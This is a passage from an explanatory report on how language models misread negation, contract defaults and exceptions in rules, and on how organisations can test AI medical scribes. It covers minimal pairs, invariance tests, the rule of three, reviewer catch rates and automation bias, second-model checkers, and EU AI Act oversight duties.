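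Language models also rely on what contracts usually contain. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tested whether six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, could identify a hidden clause from the rest of the contract. On 119 recent contracts, they were right 87% of the time, and 93.6% when the clause matched the usual default. In another experiment, which reversed the orientation of contracts, accuracy was only about 60%.

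This resembles the way base models complete "not an amphibian" with "frog", giving the usual answer despite the text. But the default is a reasonable guess if the rest of the contract doesn't settle the matter. All six models missed the same five contracts, and those misses make up about a third of their errors. Either the models share a bias or those five contracts don't contain enough information.

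Reading a statute means finding the conditions under which a rule applies and the legal consequences if they hold. *ANNOTARES* (2026) tested this on German laws and found that systems were generally better at identifying consequences than conditions. Most methods gave promising results but often got the exact boundaries of a passage wrong. A program with hand-written rules did relatively well on two statutes from outside the training data, apparently because the sentences happened to suit its rules, but it still performed too poorly for practical use.

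Models also disagree about whether an exception to a rule applies when a person only hints at it. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), six models judged Korean customer-support conversations against written rules. In 36 cases, an exception covered the customer's situation, but the customer said so only indirectly. Between 43% and 92% of verdicts in these cases followed the literal wording, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave nearly the same verdicts each time it repeated a case, so the disagreement between models was mostly not random. Its verdicts also varied with the language of the rules. It read the exception literally in 78% of verdicts with Korean rules and 65% with English ones. Two people with the same contract problem could likewise get different advice from different models, although the study tested customer support, not law.

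### Sources and accuracy in news answers

The largest recent study of news comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. The main figures appear in AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*:

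- 45% of answers had at least one significant issue.
- 31% had serious problems with sources, such as missing or incorrect attributions.
- 20% had major problems with accuracy, including invented details and outdated information.

The last two figures overlap, since at least 6% of answers must have had both problems. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

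The 31% includes answers that credited a claim to the wrong person or outlet, but it also includes answers that named no source, so it doesn't measure misattribution alone. A toolkit that accompanies the BBC/EBU study lists invented sources separately from incorrect attribution of material that one outlet republished from another. Outdated information isn't necessarily a misreading either, because the assistant may have correctly reported an old article.

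The EBU found some improvement over a BBC study from earlier the same year, but noted that the results were not directly comparable. The EBU study does not seem to have been repeated in 2026, so its figures describe the assistants of 2025.

### Do benchmark scores predict errors in use?

None of these evaluations compared errors in practical use with scores on discourse relations or discourse trees. They therefore provide no direct evidence that a model with a low PDTB score will write worse clinical notes, or that raising the score would make the notes safer.

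Benchmark scores are probably not closely connected to errors in practical use. A benchmark gives a model one score, but the same GPT-4 wrote 9 unsupported sentences in one of Asgari and colleagues' set-ups and 54 in another. A single sentence in the prompt also nearly doubled the number of generalised summaries DeepSeek wrote. Low scores on discourse relations seem to come in large part from unfamiliar labels, such as Conjunction and Level-of-detail, which a medical scribe never has to choose between.

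Even a high score on questions about chest X-rays can be an unreliable guide to a model's skill. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* reports that Mistral-Small-4, a model with 119 billion parameters, kept 86% of its correct answers when it was given no X-ray. A hospital that chose this model for its score would have learned very little about how well it reads X-rays.

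The errors models make in practice resemble those they make on tests. Both as medical scribes and on benchmarks, models reverse negations, treat events as real when somebody only mentioned them, and get the order of events wrong. A model that often misreads "not" in short questions will probably sometimes misread it in a consultation too. But this resemblance doesn't show whether the models that make more of these errors on a test also make more of them in use.

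To find out, researchers would have to score many models on a test of, say, negation, then count the negation errors in notes that each model wrote with the same prompt. The counting would be expensive. At the rate Asgari and colleagues found, 35 notes contain about 1,000 sentences and four negation errors. A model with half that error rate would make two, and the difference could easily be luck, so doctors would have to check several hundred notes per model to tell the two apart.

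## Testing a system before it is relied on

An organisation can learn how its own scribe handles "not" by writing test texts in which the "not" matters and only one answer is right, rather than by reading hundreds of notes.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two texts that differ in one small detail, such as who acts, a "not" or a connective. The first pair below comes from the example text, and the other two could come from a clinic:

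| What differs | First text | Second text | Question | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Kim pushed Mary. She fell. | Mary pushed Kim. She fell. | Who fell? | Mary / Kim |
| "Not" | The patient is allergic to penicillin. | The patient is not allergic to penicillin. | Is penicillin an allergy risk for her? | Yes / No |
| Connective | The rash appeared after she took the drug. | The rash appeared because she took the drug. | Does the text state that the drug caused the rash? | No / Yes |

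A system can be tested on pairs of questions that differ only in a detail that changes the answer, such as a "not". A system that overlooks the detail gives the same answer to both questions, so its accuracy is 50% even though it never gets a whole pair right. It therefore makes more sense to score pairs than single questions. If a system answers all of 100 questions correctly without the "not" and 60 of them with it, its accuracy is 80%, but it fails on 40% of the pairs. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) applied this scoring to larger groups of similar texts, called contrast sets, and gave a model credit only if it got every text in the set right.

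Short questions don't test the whole system. Asgari and colleagues found that errors depend on the set-up around the model, so the organisation should also change one line of a real transcript, run both versions through its usual set-up and compare the notes. Somebody has to read the changed transcript first, because one altered line can clash with the rest. For example, a sensible reader might suspect a mistake in "The teacher saw it, so Kim was not punished". A second person should also answer the short questions without seeing the answer key, which would expose bad questions like the one about whether the man hunted the deer.

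### Rewording and repeated asking

Some tests need no answer key. "She has no allergies" and "She isn't allergic to anything" mean the same thing, so an AI medical scribe should record the same fact for both. Because this test only compares outputs, an organisation can run it on thousands of its own documents without labelling them.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) borrowed this kind of test from software engineering and named it an invariance test. The testing method it introduced, CheckList, also includes tests in which a change should alter the output in a predictable way, and sets of simple examples with known answers. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapted CheckList's edits, such as typos and synonyms, to large language models.

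A system that misreads the original sentence and the reworded one in the same way will pass an invariance test, so these tests can't replace minimal pairs. The rewording must also keep the meaning, so a test can't replace "not happy" with "unhappy".

Running the same text several times shows whether a right answer was partly luck. If a system misreads a certain sentence in one run out of ten, a single run has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and ten runs have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10). The wording of a note will vary harmlessly between runs, so testers should compare one fact, such as whether the note lists an allergy. Stable answers can still be wrong, as Gemini's often were in the test by Dentella and colleagues. The organisation should also repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the model or the prompt.

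### No errors in 300 trials

Suppose an organisation checks 300 randomly chosen notes and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A rate much above 1% is therefore unlikely, but a rate of 1% is still possible. The general formula for the chance of finding no errors in n trials, with an error rate of p, is (1 − p)^n. Setting it to 5% gives the rule of three:

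highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / n

The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. "Plausible" here means at 95% confidence.

| Trials without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One error in 300 notes would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The rule applies only to texts like the ones in the sample, so success on 300 minimal pairs doesn't show how often the system errs in ordinary notes.

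If 1% of notes contain an error and a hospital produces 10,000 notes a month, 100 of them will be faulty. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors leaves 20 in the records each month. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* cites a commentary that puts the overall error rate of modern scribes at about 1–3%, so 1% is at the low end, though the commentary's figure may not be a rate per note. At the rate Asgari and colleagues found, negation errors alone would exceed 1,200 a month.

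Checking a sample of real notes is feasible. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which physicians checked 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes and rated the potential harm of each error from 0 to 5. Their form listed four kinds of error: accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. An organisation looking for misreadings should add separate categories for reversed negations, wrong causes and wrong speakers.

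### When errors cluster

The rule of three assumes the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are sentences from 30 notes, and whatever causes one error tends to affect the whole note, the test counts as fewer than 300 independent trials. In the worst case it counts as only 30, and the highest plausible error rate is 10%. Asking 100 questions three times each doesn't make 300 independent trials either.

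Errors can also cluster in one kind of consultation. Suppose that 5% of consultations are by telephone, and the scribe writes a faulty note for one in five of those but for none of the others. The overall error rate is still 1%, but even a large test will find no errors if it uses only face-to-face consultations.

A system's users may know where testers should look for errors. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British GPs who use AI scribes, 38% reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% reported more with complex medical histories. Testers would need about 300 error-free notes from each of these two kinds of consultation to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its notes contain errors.

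### How many errors reviewers catch

The 80% in the example may be too high. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes by almost 90%, from 63.6% to 7.8%, but misheard words are probably easier to spot than a missing "not".

*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, from PcMED Project, summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which reviewers did much worse. Twenty primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four. Nine in ten considered the drafts trustworthy. If reviewers missed errors at the same rate here, 67 of the 100 monthly errors would remain instead of 20.

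A doctor who reviews a note of her own consultation can compare it with her memory, which should help her catch errors. But errors were far more common in the simulation than in real use, with more than a fifth of the drafts faulty. Someone who has read 99 correct notes in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

The tendency to rely too much on a machine is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

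Training may not be enough to keep users from being misled by a model's errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors reasoned significantly worse about the cases than those who received correct advice.

Other results look more reassuring, partly because of how researchers count. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in only 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, but the 560 include all the cases in which the advice was right or the expert was already wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians on 736 decisions. Counted the same way, these physicians gave up a correct answer for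 wrong advice only 2% of the time. The figure that matters for judging a reviewer is how often they give in when they are right and the AI is wrong. The physicians did so in 17 of 48 such cases, or 35%.

All of these are experiments, and most test medical decisions rather than proofreading. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) point out in *From authoring to editing* that the published studies of scribes in everyday use don't measure whether clinicians catch the errors. In the British survey, 41% of the GPs corrected nearly all their AI-written documents, while 16% corrected a tenth of them or fewer.

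An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting errors in practice notes, which Raka and colleagues recommend for training. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 70% and 90%. The planted errors should include omissions, because reviewers can't see missing information in the note itself.

### Safeguards

One common safeguard is to show the source passage next to each statement. A reviewer who sees "no, I haven't had a fever" beside "patient reports fever" will notice the reversal, and a simple program can check that the quotation occurs in the transcript. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw an AI system's answer and its sources. The study didn't measure how much the sources contributed, because no group saw the answers without them.

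Sources can also make a wrong answer more convincing. When the AI was wrong and the physician had initially been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The numbers are small, and some physicians may have rated a source as supportive because they already found the wrong answer plausible. Still, a genuine quotation can mislead. A doctor might say "I'll give you the injection now" and change her mind a minute later, so the quotation alone doesn't prove that the patient got it.

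Another option is to let the system abstain when it is unsure. This helps only if it abstains on the notes it is more likely to get wrong. If it declines 10% of the 10,000 notes at random, doctors have to write 1,000 notes and only 10 of the 100 errors disappear. GPT-4 tended to answer that a story contained too little information when it contained enough, which shows that models don't always abstain in the right cases. An organisation can test the system's choices by making it write the notes it declined and checking whether they contain more errors than the rest.

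A second model can check the first model's output. The best recent evidence comes from tests on scientific papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, so different systems miss partly different errors. The seven they all missed were omissions. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems found 57–73% of even the subtle planted errors. Checking a note against a transcript may be easier than finding a flaw in a paper.

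Litvak didn't count false alarms, which matter a lot when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 notes are faulty, and a checker flags 71 of them along with 5% of the good notes. Only one in eight of the 566 flagged notes is then faulty. If reviewers read only the flagged notes and catch 80% of the errors, they correct 57 faulty notes and leave 43. Reading every note with the same care would leave 20. The checker would do more good as an addition to full review. Only about six errors would remain if the checker and the reviewers missed errors independently, but errors that are hard for one are probably often hard for the other.

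A check by the same model that produced the work seems to add little independence. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a model that reviewed work in a fresh session found 48% of factual errors and 13% of errors that depended on context, compared with 50% and 18% when it reviewed the work in the original session.

A small model trained for one narrow task is cheaper to run and easier to keep unchanged. *ProReviewer* (2026), a reviewing system built on a model with 8 billion parameters, found 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers, compared with 21% for a prompted system built on a model with 397 billion. The difference is about seven papers and could be due to chance. Both systems missed most of the errors, and ProReviewer often missed reversals of cause and effect. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, two open reviewing systems specialised for machine-learning papers found less than 3% of the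 planted errors, even in their own field. A small model would probably be better suited to a narrower job, such as deciding whether a patient confirmed or denied each symptom. The organisation would have to test the model on its own texts, since systems trained on newspapers did much worse on speeches and novels.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules on accuracy and human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples such as robot-assisted surgery, sorting job applications and credit scoring. A program that rejects an applicant because it misread "has never missed a deadline" would fall under these rules. Medical scribes are less clear. The Act's definition of a safety component leaves out systems meant only to assist users or save time, but a scribe could still be high-risk if it counts as a regulated medical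 device.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently, and their accuracy and the measure used must be stated in their instructions. The article sets no minimum. A supplier could state an overall accuracy that hides a weakness with negation, so a buyer should ask for separate figures on negation.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on suppliers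 neglects design and working conditions as causes of automation bias. The experiments support part of this concern, since reviewers who know about the bias can still miss errors.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

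One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems is finished, the one on suppliers' quality management. Until the duties apply, an organisation that wants to know how often a system reverses a negation will have to get the figure from the supplier by contract or measure it itself.
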